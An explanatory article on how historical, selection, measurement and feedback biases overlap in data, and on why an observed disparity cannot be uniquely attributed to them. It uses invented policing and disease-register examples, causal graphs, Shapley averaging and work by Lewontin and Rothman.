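# Overlapping sources of bias in data, and how to attribute a disparity to its causes

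## What are the main sources of bias, and how do they enter the same data?

A disparity is a difference between groups of people in some measured quantity, such as arrests per thousand residents, the share of borrowers who repay, or the rate at which doctors diagnose a disease. The term covers any such difference, whatever its cause and whether or not it is fair. Statisticians, epidemiologists and, more recently, machine learning researchers have proposed many explanations for disparities. Most of these explanations describe one of four sources, which usually occur together.

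*Historical bias* is a real difference between groups that past or present unfair conditions have produced. It would appear in the data even with perfect sampling and measurement. *Selection bias* arises when inclusion in the data depends on variables that matter to the comparison. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of Street Bump, an app that Boston used to collect pothole reports from the sensors in residents' phones. The reports reflected smartphone ownership, which was higher in wealthier parts of the city. *Measurement bias* arises when errors in the recorded values differ between groups. For instance, a credit file that counts only loans from formal banks understates the repayment record of immigrant communities that lend informally. *Feedback bias* arises when earlier decisions or predictions shape the data used for later ones. If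 a property website publishes a low price forecast for a house, the forecast may put buyers off and lower the sale price, which then enters the website's data.

Much of this vocabulary comes from Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019). They argued that the term "biased data" covers too many different problems to be useful in solving them, and named six sources of harm: historical, representation, measurement, aggregation, evaluation and deployment bias. The final version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021), added learning bias, in which a choice made during training widens a gap in a model's performance. Aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias mostly arise once the data exist, when engineers build, test and use a model.

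Representation bias is similar to selection bias but broader. If pregnant people make up 5% of a population, they also make up 5% of a perfectly drawn sample, which still gives a model few examples of them to learn from. In both versions, feedback appears as a hazard of uneven measurement and has no heading of its own. For example, managers who watch one group of factory workers more closely see more errors there, which can lead them to watch that group even more closely.

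### Statistical error and injustice

"Bias" has two meanings in this literature. In statistics, an estimate is biased when its average differs from the true value. In wider use, bias means a disparity that people object to on social grounds. Barocas and colleagues illustrate both meanings with Amazon. If the company's predicted delivery times were consistently a few hours too early, that would be statistical bias. For the wider meaning, they cite a 2016 investigation which found that, in many US cities, Black residents were less than half as likely as White residents to live in neighbourhoods Amazon had chosen for free same-day delivery. Amazon answered that it had designed the system around efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. The disparity exists whatever the merits of that answer, but the disparity alone does not establish intent. Whether it amounts to discrimination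 depends on whether it is justified and whether it does harm.

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, apply the same distinction to datasets. They use "statistical bias" to mean a systematic mismatch between the sample and the world as it is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or measurement error. Data have societal bias when they reflect objectionable social structures, even if they record them accurately. A measure of crime with no statistical bias would still have societal bias, because crime rates reflect social conditions and how a society defines crime. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) restates the scheme in terms of three worlds: the world as it should and could be, the world as it is, and the world according to the data. Societal bias lies between the first and second, and statistical bias between the second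 and third. The paper also allows that groups may come to differ in the actual world without any injustice.

Selection and measurement bias are errors in the statistical sense, meaning that a correct figure exists and better records would come closer to it. Historical bias is instead a real difference that arose through an unfair process. Identifying it takes historical evidence of how the difference arose and a moral standard for judging the process unfair. Feedback can be of either kind, since it may change only what officials record or, as with the house price, change the outcome itself.

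### One record, from offence to patrol

Two neighbourhoods, Eastside and Westside, have 1,000 adults each. The figures in this example are invented, but the steps it describes are common. A is the group a person belongs to, here the neighbourhood. Y is the true outcome, which is 1 if the person commits a certain offence during the year and 0 if not. Y\* is the recorded outcome, which is 1 if the police arrest the person for that offence. S is 1 if the person appears in the dataset and 0 if not.

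In the first year, 60 adults in Eastside and 50 in Westside commit the offence. Suppose the difference results from decades of banks and employers shunning Eastside. This is historical bias, and it is present in Y before anyone records any data. Suresh and Guttag give a similar example, in which a perfectly measured crime variable could still reflect whatever led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods.

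The police spend 60% of their patrol hours in Eastside and 40% in Westside. Officers stop people where they patrol, and some stops end in an arrest. Suppose they arrest 30% of Eastside's 60 offenders, 20% of Westside's 50, and nobody who is innocent. Those percentages are the detection rates, the share of true cases in each group that are recorded as cases. The arrest register then lists 18 people from Eastside and 10 from Westside, a ratio of 1.8 to 1, although the ratio of offenders is only 1.2 to 1.

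The same decision about patrols leads to selection bias or measurement bias, depending on the dataset and the question. Across the two neighbourhoods, 82 offenders escaped arrest. If a researcher lists all 2,000 residents and treats everyone without an arrest as law-abiding, those 82 people are in the data with the wrong value (Y is 1 but Y\* is 0), which is measurement bias. A researcher who uses only the arrest register has selection bias instead, because the 82 are missing from the data (S is 0).

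Developers then use the register to build a risk score, an estimate of how likely a defendant is to offend again, which judges consult when they decide whom to release before trial. The developers need past defendants whose later conduct they can check. As Mitchell and colleagues explain, this restricts them to people whom judges released, because someone in jail cannot be re-arrested. Judges have therefore added a second selection to the one the police made. The score's label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, is re-arrest rather than re-offending. Because patrols are heavier in Eastside, the same conduct leads to re-arrest more often there, so the measurement bias of the first dataset recurs in the second.

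Meanwhile, the police allocate next year's patrol hours in proportion to this year's arrests. Eastside had 18 of the 28 arrests, so its share of the hours rises from 60% to 64%. If detection rates change in proportion to patrol hours, they become about 32% in Eastside and 18% elsewhere. Even if nobody's behavior changes, the same 60 offenders in Eastside and 50 elsewhere then lead to about 19.3 and 8.9 arrests on average, a ratio of nearly 2.2 to 1.

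The historical difference causes this growth, because under the proportional rule each round multiplies the arrest ratio by 1.2, the ratio of true offending. If the two neighbourhoods had offended at the same rate, the arrest ratio would have stayed at 1.5 to 1 every year, solely because of the original allocation of patrols. Researchers on predictive policing have modelled loops of this kind in much more detail. Feedback can also change Y. If people lose their jobs because of an arrest, and unemployment leads some of them to offend, then part of the next gap in offending will be real, and policing will have helped to cause it.

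### Causal graphs

Researchers draw such chains as causal graphs. Each variable is a node, and an arrow marks a direct effect of the variable at its tail on the variable at its head. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, introduce the idea with an imaginary finding from dentistry: people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. Bookshelves do not protect anyone's gums. Richer and better-educated people tend to own more of them and also to get better dental care, so the picture is

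bookshelves ← socioeconomic position → gum disease.

Socioeconomic position is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. A *mediator* is a variable through which one variable affects another. Here, knowledge of oral hygiene could play that part:

socioeconomic position → knowledge of oral hygiene → gum disease.

A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, as in

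poor plaque control → gum disease ← faulty immune response.

Plaque and an immune fault can both cause gum disease. The two causes may be unrelated in the general population, but restricting the data to patients with the disease creates a correlation between them. If a patient has very little plaque, an immune fault becomes the likely explanation.

Selection bias often has this structure. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes cases where both the exposure and the outcome affect whether a person is in the study sample. The sample is then already restricted by a collider, even if the analyst did not choose to restrict it. The classic example is Berkson's bias, in which two risk factors that are unrelated in the population are negatively correlated among hospital patients.

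In the two-neighbourhood example, historical bias runs from A to Y through unfair conditions, which act as a mediator. Measurement bias requires an arrow from A to Y\* as well as the one from Y to Y\*, because the neighbourhood affects the chance of arrest for a given offence. Selection enters through S, which becomes a collider when both A and Y have arrows into it. Feedback is harder to draw because a causal graph cannot contain loops. Each year needs its own nodes, with an arrow from last year's arrests to this year's patrols and another from those patrols to this year's arrests.

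An arrow out of A is hard to interpret as a causal effect, because it is not obvious what it would mean to change a person's race or sex without changing anything else. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, note that one can instead read A as marking which group a person belongs to, and its arrows as differences between groups rather than causal effects.

The *estimand* is the quantity a study aims to estimate, including the population it refers to. An estimand is *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine a single value for it. If the graph gives a detection rate of 30% for the arrow from Y to Y\*, then 18 arrests imply 60 offenders, and the number of offenders in Eastside is identified. Without the rate, 18 arrests are consistent with any number of offenders from 18 to 1,000, and a larger register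 of the same kind would not identify the number.

The causal graph has to come largely from knowledge of the setting because, as *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* warns, different causal structures can produce the same statistical associations.

### Two meanings of confounding

People use "confounding" to mean both a common cause and any mix of influences, which causes confusion in this subject. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, trace the idea to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1843 that the known circumstances of an experiment must not have effects that an observer could confound with those under study. Their modern version compares a population that received a treatment with one that did not. The observed difference between them is the effect of the treatment on the treated population plus the difference the two populations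 would have shown if neither had received it. Confounding is present when that second difference is not zero, usually because the treatment and the outcome have a common cause.

Greenland and his co-authors also record two other uses of the word. Some statisticians apply it to non-collapsibility, in which a measure of association has one value within every subgroup and a different value in the whole population. In experimental design, it can refer to effects that a particular design cannot separate. Writers on biased data often use it in something close to this experimental sense, to mean that several sources have contributed to one gap and their contributions cannot be told apart from the data.

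A confounder and an inseparable mixture are different problems, and removing the first may leave the second. Suppose that poverty leads to both more offending and heavier patrols in Eastside, which makes it a confounder of patrols and offending. If the police chief instead allocated patrol hours by tossing a coin, poverty would no longer affect patrols, and the confounder would be gone. But the arrest ratio would still combine offending with detection, and nobody could tell from the register how much each contributed. Calling such sources "overlapping" avoids confusing the two problems.

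### How often the sources overlap

Biases also commonly overlap outside policing. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) examines an Australian study of breastfeeding and childhood asthma. The study included only families in which a parent consented and understood English, and many were lost before the follow-up at age six. It relied on parents' reports of both breastfeeding and asthma, and it did not measure earlier hypertension, a possible confounder. Selection, measurement and confounding could therefore all have biased the same estimate. Such biases can depend on one another and can push an estimate in different directions.

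Fawkes and colleagues reviewed the benchmark datasets that machine learning researchers use to test fairness methods, excluded those with no concrete decision behind them, and judged whether the rest had three types of bias. Of the remaining datasets, 69% had proxy-label bias, which occurs when the label is an imperfect stand-in for the outcome of interest, as a performance review is for an employee's quality. They found selection bias in 85%, and bias from what they call "extra-classificatory policies" also in 85%. Every dataset had at least one of these biases, and 61% had all three.

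An extra-classificatory policy is a practice of a firm that affects the outcome a model predicts but is separate from the decision the model informs. For example, a bank might use one model to approve loans and an older formula to set interest rates. A higher rate makes a loan harder to repay. If the formula gives one group higher rates than its finances warrant, that group will default more often, and the bank's records of those defaults will be accurate. A model trained on the records will rate the group as a worse risk, which then appears to justify refusing it loans. This involves two of the four sources of bias. The bank's rates create historical bias, and feedback begins once the defaults guide its next decisions.

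Fawkes et al. give the number of datasets as 14, but their appendix lists only 12 with a real decision task. Of those 12, nine have proxy-label bias (75%), 11 have selection bias (92%), 11 have policy bias (92%) and eight have all three (67%). The published percentages fit a total of 13 instead. With either total, most of the datasets have all three biases, but the collection is hardly representative of datasets in general. Of the eight with all three, two derive from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and four concern students and academic admissions.

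The audit also records only whether a bias is present, not how large it is. A dataset on diabetes patients counts as having proxy-label bias because it uses hospital readmission as a sign of recurring illness, a proxy that Fawkes and colleagues consider fairly reasonable. It counts as much in the totals as the crime datasets, where the proxy depends on what people report and whom the police pursue. Fawkes and colleagues had to compute bounds on the fairness measures, under assumed amounts of each bias, to learn how much such biases could matter.

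## Why does an observed gap not reveal which bias produced it?

Many different combinations of biases can produce the same gap. In a hypothetical example, a health authority keeps a register of 800 adults, 400 from each of two groups. Every year, doctors mark which of them they have diagnosed with a certain disease. This year they marked 40 people in group 1 and 80 in group 2, so the recorded rates are 10% and 20%. The doctors never diagnose a healthy person, but they miss some people who are ill.

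### Four explanations of one gap

Each row of the table would produce exactly these figures. Where a cell holds two percentages, group 1 comes first.

| Explanation | True rates in the population | Detection rates | Who enters the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference | 20% and 40% | 50% and 50% | Illness makes no difference |
| Unequal detection | 40% and 40% | 25% and 50% | Illness makes no difference |
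| Selective entry | 20% and 20% | 50% and 50% | In group 2, ill people are 8/3 times as likely to enter as healthy people |
| Feedback | 40% and 40% | 37.5% in both at first, 25% and 50% now | Illness makes no difference |

If the difference is real, 80 people on the register in group 1 and 160 in group 2 are ill, and doctors find half of the ill people in each group. This is historical bias if unfair conditions, such as damp housing, made group 2 sicker. The register would look the same if group 2 were sicker only because its members are older.

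Under unequal detection, 160 people in each group are ill. Doctors find a quarter of the ill people in group 1 and half of those in group 2, perhaps because group 1 has fewer clinics. Measurement bias accounts for the whole gap, and group 1, which has the lower recorded rate, gets worse care.

For selective entry, suppose each group has 1,000 adults, 200 of them ill. In group 1, 40% of both the ill and the healthy join the register, which gives 80 ill people and 320 healthy ones. In group 2, many people join only when they feel unwell, so 80% of the ill join but only 30% of the healthy, which gives 160 ill people and 240 healthy ones. Doctors again identify half of the ill people on the register, 40 in group 1 and 80 in group 2.

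In the feedback explanation, the two groups are treated equally at first. Each has 160 ill people on the register, and doctors detect 37.5% of them, or about 60 per group. By chance, the first year's figures are 58 diagnoses in group 1 and 62 in group 2. Each year the authority then moves some screening to whichever group had more diagnoses the year before, which raises that group's detection rate by 2.5 percentage points and lowers the other's by as much. If group 2 stays ahead, five moves bring the detection rates to 25% in group 1 and 50% in group 2. The authority stops there because group 1 is down to a minimum service.

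Unequal detection and feedback differ only in their history. This year's true rates, detection rates and register are the same under both, so no study of this year alone could tell the two apart. But they need different remedies. If group 1's detection rate had always been low, new clinics for that group would be enough. Under feedback, the authority would also have to change how it allocates screening, or another chance difference could start the process again.

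### Opposite biases can cancel

Biases can also combine to leave no gap. Suppose the true rates of an illness are 20% in group 1 and 40% in group 2, and the detection rates are 50% and 25%. The recorded rate is then 10% in both groups, although group 2 has twice the rate of illness and its ill members have half the chance of a diagnosis. Anyone who looked for bias only where there was a gap would miss the difference in detection.

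Exact cancellation requires a coincidence, but partial cancellation does not, because a single cause can push the recorded rate both up and down. Poverty, for example, can make people ill and also keep them away from doctors. If the authority then improved detection in group 2 to 50%, the recorded rates would become 10% and 20%. The improvement would seem to have created a disparity that had been there all along.

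Differences between subgroups can also cancel out. Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki (2023), in *Dissecting Causal Biases*, point out that an employer can treat women and men almost equally, and liberals and conservatives almost equally, while discriminating against liberal women. Suppose an employer hires 10% of liberal women and of conservative men, but 30% of conservative women and of liberal men. If each subgroup has the same number of applicants, the employer hires 20% of women, men, liberals and conservatives alike.

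### More unknowns than observations

The general reason for the ambiguity is that there are more unknown mechanisms than observed quantities. For one group, let p be the true rate in the population, d the detection rate, and s the chance that an ill person enters the register divided by the chance that a healthy person does. The recorded rate r is then

r = d × ps / (ps + 1 − p).

The fraction is the share of people on the register who are ill. If illness does not affect entry to the register, s is 1 and the formula simplifies to r = dp. Two groups give two equations with six unknowns, and a larger register would not add an equation.

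Even if s is 1 in both groups, the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 100% in group 1 and from 20% to 100% in group 2. Group 1's true rate could be as much as 80 percentage points above group 2's or as much as 90 points below it. For instance, true rates of 50% and 25%, with detection rates of 20% and 80%, would produce the same recorded rates, although illness would be twice as common in group 1. The register does rule out some combinations. If s is 1, for example, the detection rate in group 2 cannot be below 20%.

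Adding columns to the register does not necessarily help. If it included age, an analyst could calculate a recorded rate for each age band, but each band would have its own p, d and s. The extra data can narrow the possibilities only if the analyst assumes something that links the bands, such as that doctors detect the disease equally well at every age.

The equation also leaves out some mechanisms. *A roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Wijesuriya and colleagues, distinguishes two ways in which measurement error can depend on a person's group. Group membership can shift the recorded value directly, or change how closely the recorded value follows the true one. Unequal detection works in the second way. Overdiagnosis in group 2 would be closer to a direct shift. Suppose the true rate were 20% and the detection rate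 50% in both groups. If doctors also wrongly diagnosed one in eight healthy people in group 2, the recorded rates would again be 10% and 20%. Feedback adds more unknowns, because each past year had its own detection rates.

Each of the four explanations also involves only one cause. A real gap will usually have several, and dividing the gap among them first requires defining what counts as each cause's share.

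### Confounding, selection and measurement in a linear model

Binkytė and colleagues worked out how large a bias is when its mechanism is fully known. Their running example is an automated system that selects job applicants. A is an applicant's political belief, measured here as degree of conservatism, and Y is the system's score for the applicant. The model is linear, and every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each arrow has a coefficient, which is the change in the variable at its head, in standard deviations, when the variable at its tail rises by one standard deviation. The coefficient on the arrow from A to Y, α, is the discrimination they want to measure. The bias is the estimate minus α.

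In the confounding case, socioeconomic status affects both belief (with coefficient β) and the score (γ). The slope of Y on A is then α + βγ, so

confounding bias = βγ.

The bias is zero if status does not affect belief or does not affect the score, and it grows as either effect becomes stronger. If belief has no effect on the score, the bias approaches 1 when status almost completely determines both. The bias can also be negative. If βγ equals −α, the system discriminates but the data show no association between belief and score.

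In the selection case, the data come mainly from trade union records. Belief affects union activism (η), and so does getting the job (ε). The formula given by Binkytė and colleagues simplifies to

selection bias = −ε(1 − α²)(η + αε) / (1 − (η + αε)²).

The bias is zero if the outcome does not affect activism (ε = 0), if the direct effect of belief on activism cancels its indirect effect through the outcome (η + αε = 0), or in the extreme case where belief alone determines the outcome. Even if belief has no direct effect on activism, selection on the outcome still distorts any real effect of belief. The bias is largest when belief and the outcome together almost completely determine activism. With α = 0, η = 0.6 and ε = 0.8, for example, they determine it completely, and the bias is −0.75 although belief has no effect on the outcome. Values of η closer to 1 allow even larger biases. The formula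 applies to comparisons between people with the same level of activism, so the bias would be somewhat different in a dataset of everyone above a certain level.

Binkytė and colleagues use "measurement bias" for an error in the confounder, whereas in the register example the error is in the outcome. Suppose that an analyst wants to adjust for socioeconomic status but has only postcodes, which status affects with coefficient λ. The adjustment leaves

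measurement bias = βγ(1 − λ²) / (1 − λ²β²).

The remaining bias is zero if postcode tracks status perfectly or if there was no confounding. For given β and γ, it is largest when postcode is unrelated to status, because adjusting for postcode then removes none of the confounding bias βγ. Even a good proxy can leave a lot of bias. If postcode has a correlation of 0.8 with status, 43% of the confounding bias remains when β is 0.5, and 75% when β is 0.9.

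These formulas give the bias when the coefficients are known, but an observed gap is not enough to determine them. A slope of 0.3 could come from discrimination alone (α = 0.3), confounding alone (α = 0, β = 0.6, γ = 0.5), or selection alone (α = 0, η = 0.6, ε = −0.32).

Measuring a third variable does not always show whether a gap comes from confounding or selection. When Binkytė and colleagues write the two biases in terms of correlations, they have the same formula with opposite signs. Suppose an analyst measures a variable V and finds correlations of 0.3 between A and Y, 0.6 between A and V, and 0.5 between Y and V. Adjusting for V reduces the slope of Y on A from 0.3 to 0. If V is a confounder, 0 is the right answer and there is no discrimination. If V is a collider, the right answer is 0.3 and the adjustment has hidden the discrimination. Both causal graphs fit all three correlations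 exactly, so the analyst needs other knowledge to choose between them, such as the order of events. For example, an applicant's family wealth comes before the hiring decision, while joining a union at work comes after it.

### "No fair lunch"

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) made this problem into a general argument about datasets of medical images, and *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) restated it. The title *No Fair Lunch* adapts the name of the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning method is best for every problem.

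Jones and Glocker divide a scan's features into those caused by the disease and those that reflect the patient's group. A dataset is unbiased if the group features don't help predict the label once the disease features are known. This can fail because the disease is more common in one group, because it looks different on that group's scans, or because doctors or software label the group's scans differently. Each of these links may be fair or unfair. They define the fairest model as the one that would classify best in a possibly hypothetical setting without the unfair links.

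The argument is that for any training dataset, one can construct two opposing causal models that fit the data equally well, where a given method or fairness measure is appropriate under only one of them. Every method for measuring or reducing bias therefore relies on causal assumptions that cannot come from the dataset, including moral ones about which links a model should use.

Jones and colleagues give pairs of examples that they say observational data alone cannot distinguish. In one pair, age is correlated with Alzheimer's disease in a set of brain scans, and race is correlated with disease in a set of skin images. Age is a genuine risk factor for Alzheimer's, so a model should use signs of age in the scans. The correlation with race arose because unequal access to dermatology clinics affected who entered the dataset, and a model that relied on that correlation would make too many or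 too few diagnoses elsewhere. A method that removes information about the group might help with the skin images, but it would worsen predictions from the brain scans.

The argument's factual claim is that more than one causal structure could have produced the same data, though further evidence can sometimes show which one did. It also makes a moral claim, that someone has to judge which causal links are fair because measurement cannot settle that.

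The factual claim also holds for every dataset only if one may propose any causal model. Jones and colleagues accept that when only a few structures are possible, tests of conditional independence may be enough to tell them apart. These tests check whether two variables remain correlated among people who have the same value of a third. If A and Y are uncorrelated in the population but correlated among people with the same value of V, then V is probably a collider. A confounder could produce that pattern only if its influence exactly cancelled a direct effect of A on Y, but that possibility weakens this test too.

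*Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) proves a stronger result of this kind, that under certain assumptions confounding, selection and transportability bias each produce a distinct pattern of covariances. Transportability bias arises when researchers apply a finding to a population in which some hidden variable has a different distribution. The assumptions include a hidden variable with only two values, which are equally common in the cases of confounding and selection. The result is consistent with "no fair lunch" because it starts from a short list of possible mechanisms, which an analyst needs outside knowledge to justify.

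### Facts that would rule out an explanation

To check the explanations for the gap in the health register, researchers could give a reliable test to a random sample of the people on it and compare the results with the doctors' diagnoses. A detection rate of 50% in both groups would rule out unequal detection and feedback. Rates of 25% in one group and 50% in the other would rule out a purely real difference and purely selective entry.

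Once researchers know the detection rates, they can correct the recorded figures, as in the arrest example. *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (2012) describes algebraic methods for removing bias due to measurement error in more complicated causal problems. Binkytė and colleagues make a similar correction for variables with two values, assuming the error rates are known.

Detection rates alone would not let researchers tell a real difference from selective entry, because in both cases they would find that 20% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 on the register were ill. They would also need to know about the adults outside the register. A census headcount would not be enough, because in the selective-entry example the register includes 400 of the 1,000 adults in each group, so it seems to cover both groups equally well. If the register included every adult, selective entry would be impossible.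 Otherwise, researchers could test a random sample of the whole population. True rates of 20% in group 1 and 40% in group 2 would point to a real difference, 20% in both groups would point to selective entry, and 40% in both would point to unequal detection or feedback.

Researchers need data from earlier years to distinguish constant unequal detection from feedback. If detection had always been unequal, the recorded rates would have been about 10% and 20% every year. Under feedback, both rates would have started at about 15%, then one would have fallen to 10% and the other risen to 20%, one percentage point at a time. Rates that started out equal would therefore rule out constant unequal detection.

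Such a series would not by itself establish feedback. The recorded rates would have been the same if detection had stayed at 50% in both groups while the true rates moved in equal steps from 30% in both to 20% in group 1 and 40% in group 2. Researchers could rule this out with past detection rates, but those rates would not show why detection had changed. Clinics serving group 1 might have closed for reasons unrelated to earlier diagnoses, so researchers would also need to know how the authority decided where to screen.

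## What does it mean to say that part of a gap is due to one cause?

Suppose the health register covers every adult in both groups, so that selective entry is impossible, and researchers have tested everyone on it. In group 1, 128 of the 400 people are ill (32%) and doctors have diagnosed 40 of them, a detection rate of 31.25%. In group 2, 160 of the 400 are ill (40%) and doctors have diagnosed 80, a detection rate of 50%. The recorded rates are still 10% and 20%, but the gap now has two causes, because more people in group 2 are ill and doctors diagnose a larger share of those who are. Even though the researchers know all these numbers, there is more than one answer to how much of the gap is due to each cause.

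### Removing one difference at a time

A source's *contribution* is how much the gap would change if we removed that source and left everything else the same. If the source is a difference between the groups, removing it means giving both groups the same value, but the definition doesn't specify which value. We could lower group 2's values to match group 1's or raise group 1's to match group 2's.

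| Change | Recorded rates | Remaining gap (points) | Points closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% and 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Group 2 gets group 1's true rate | 10% and 16% | 6 | 4 |
| Group 2 gets group 1's detection rate | 10% and 12.5% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Group 1 gets group 2's true rate | 12.5% and 20% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Group 1 gets group 2's detection rate | 16% and 20% | 4 | 6 |

If group 2 changes, the two contributions add up to 11.5 points, which is more than the whole gap. If group 1 changes, they add up to only 8.5. Both totals differ from the gap by 1.5 points because of six diagnoses. Group 2 has 32 more ill people than group 1, and doctors find six more of those 32 than they would at group 1's lower detection rate. These six diagnoses depend on both differences, so lowering either of group 2's values eliminates them, and both contributions include them. Raising only one of group 1's values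 does not create six matching diagnoses, so neither contribution includes them.

In symbols, with p for the true rate and d for the detection rate, the gap is

d₂p₂ − d₁p₁ = d₁(p₂ − p₁) + p₁(d₂ − d₁) + (p₂ − p₁)(d₂ − d₁),

or 2.5 + 6 + 1.5 points. The last term is an *interaction*, the part that exists only because the two differences occur together.

Removing the differences one at a time always closes exactly 10 points in total, but the amount credited to each difference depends on the order. Lowering group 2's true rate first closes 4 points, and then lowering detection closes 6. Lowering detection first closes 7.5 points, which leaves 2.5 for the true rate.

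The common value also doesn't have to come from either group. If doctors found every case in both groups, the recorded rates would be 32% and 40%, so removing the difference in detection would close only 2 points of the gap. A contribution can also be negative. If an epidemic raised the true rate to 60% in both groups, the recorded rates would be 18.75% and 30%, so removing the difference in true rates would widen the gap from 10 points to 11.25.

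We also need to say what "everything else as it was" includes, because doctors who see less of a disease may become worse at spotting it. If group 2's detection rate fell to 45% as its true rate fell to 32%, its recorded rate would be 14.4%, and the change would close 5.6 points of the gap instead of 4. Both figures are correct, but 4 points is the effect of the change in illness alone, while 5.6 also includes the resulting drop in detection.

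The scale on which the gap is measured also matters. Group 2's recorded rate is twice group 1's, and that ratio is the product of 1.25 for illness and 1.6 for detection. Removing the difference in illness divides the ratio by 1.25, whether this is done before or after removing the difference in detection, and whichever group changes. There is therefore no interaction on this scale. This result depends on the recorded rate being a simple product, which it would not be if doctors also diagnosed some healthy people.

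For a practical decision, the most useful contribution is usually the one that matches the change being considered. A health authority that could bring group 1's clinics up to group 2's standard would want to know that this would narrow the gap by 6 points. The effect of making group 2's doctors worse is less useful to know, because nobody would propose doing that.

### What Shapley averaging settles

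In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. To apply it to a gap, we remove the sources in every possible order, record how much of the gap each removal closes, and average the results for each source. Removing illness as a source closes 4 points if it is removed first and 2.5 if it is removed second, so its share is 3.25 points. Removing detection closes 7.5 points if it is first and 6 if it is second, so its share is 6.75 points.

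The shares add up to the gap, and they are the same whether group 2 changes or group 1 does. A source that makes no difference in any order gets a share of zero. Shapley proved that this is the only rule with these properties that also treats interchangeable members alike and gives consistent answers when one adds two ventures together.

All six extra diagnoses required both causes, but the rule assigns half of the 1.5-point interaction to illness and half to detection, as if three diagnoses belonged to each. An equal split is a reasonable convention, but no medical fact about the six patients could confirm or refute it. The shares also don't predict the result of a policy. Improving group 1's clinics would close 6 points of the gap, not the 6.75 assigned to detection.

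The shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the causes. Suppose detection has two steps, seeing a doctor and getting the right diagnosis. In group 1, only 31.25% of ill people see a doctor, but the doctors always recognise the disease. In group 2, every ill person sees a doctor, but the doctors recognise only half of the cases. With three causes there are six possible orders, and the average share for illness rises from 3.25 points to about 3.7, although the illness and detection rates in both groups are the same as before.

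### Causes that work together

Geneticists had the same difficulty dividing human traits between genes and environment. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article, distinguished two tasks that geneticists had often confused. One is to find out which of two alternative causes produced a case, such as whether a disorder comes from a single rare gene or from many ordinary ones acting with the environment. The other is to divide one result among causes that interact, which Lewontin thought conceptually impossible for an individual case. If two men build a wall by each laying bricks, we can count the bricks each man laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks does not measure how much each man contributed.

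A diagnosis on the register is like the second wall, because it requires both an illness and a doctor who finds it. If the register instead had 30 entries from doctors and 10 that a clerk had made up, we could work out how much of the total was due to each source by counting.

Statisticians had tried to avoid the problem by dividing variation instead of the trait itself. Analysis of variance estimates how much of a trait's spread around its average goes with differences in genes, and how much with differences in environment. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which genes and environments happen to be common in the population. Suppose one variety of an organism does better in the cold and another in the heat. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, the analysis will find a large effect of genes and little interaction, although neither variety is better overall. Lewontin supported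 this with data on fruit-fly larvae, in which many of the genetic lines changed rank across three temperatures.

Lewontin also showed that removing a source of variation can increase the total. Moving all the varieties to an environment where they differ more than usual would increase the spread, much as the gap on the register would grow if both groups had a true rate of 60%. The exception is when causes are additive, meaning that each has the same effect whatever the level of the other. Researchers often assume additivity for simplicity or as a first approximation. Lewontin replied that an approximation around the population's current average holds only near that average.

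In one of his examples, genes affect skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and discrimination lowers income. In an analysis of variance, this would appear as heritability of economic success. The figure could accurately describe the population, but it would be badly wrong to conclude from it that employers' behaviour was irrelevant.

The philosopher Neven Sesardic has defended heritability estimates against Lewontin's criticism. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, suggests that the two sides have different concepts of genetic causation and different purposes. The same seems true of disagreements about gaps. The share of a gap attributed to one cause can correctly describe how two groups differ today but poorly predict what would happen if someone changed their circumstances.

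Elliott Sober's article "Apportioning Causal Responsibility" (1988) asked why an effect can be divided among its causes in some cases but not in others. He used Newtonian physics as an example where it can. When gravity and electricity act on the same particle, each force has its own size and the total force is their sum, so it is meaningful to ask how much comes from each. Illness and detection have no such separate amounts, because a correct diagnosis requires both.

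Epidemiologists have a model for causes of this kind. In the work of Kenneth Rothman, a *sufficient cause* is a minimal set of conditions that together make a disease inevitable, and each condition in the set is a *component cause*. A case of disease would not have occurred as it did without every component of its set. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate the consequence with invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

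| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

If the differences are causal, people who both smoke and drink would have a rate of 3 instead of 12 if they did not smoke, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. If they did not drink, their rate would be 4, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. The two percentages add up to 142%. On the simplest reading, six of every 12 cases occur only when smoking and drinking combine, and both percentages include those six.

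The sum of such percentages has no upper limit, because a case can have any number of component causes. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute from the 1970s over an estimate that occupational exposures cause up to 40% of cancer. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet and alcohol and objected that much less than 40% was left for occupations. The estimate may have been too high, but this objection was invalid because the same cancer can have both an occupational and a dietary cause.

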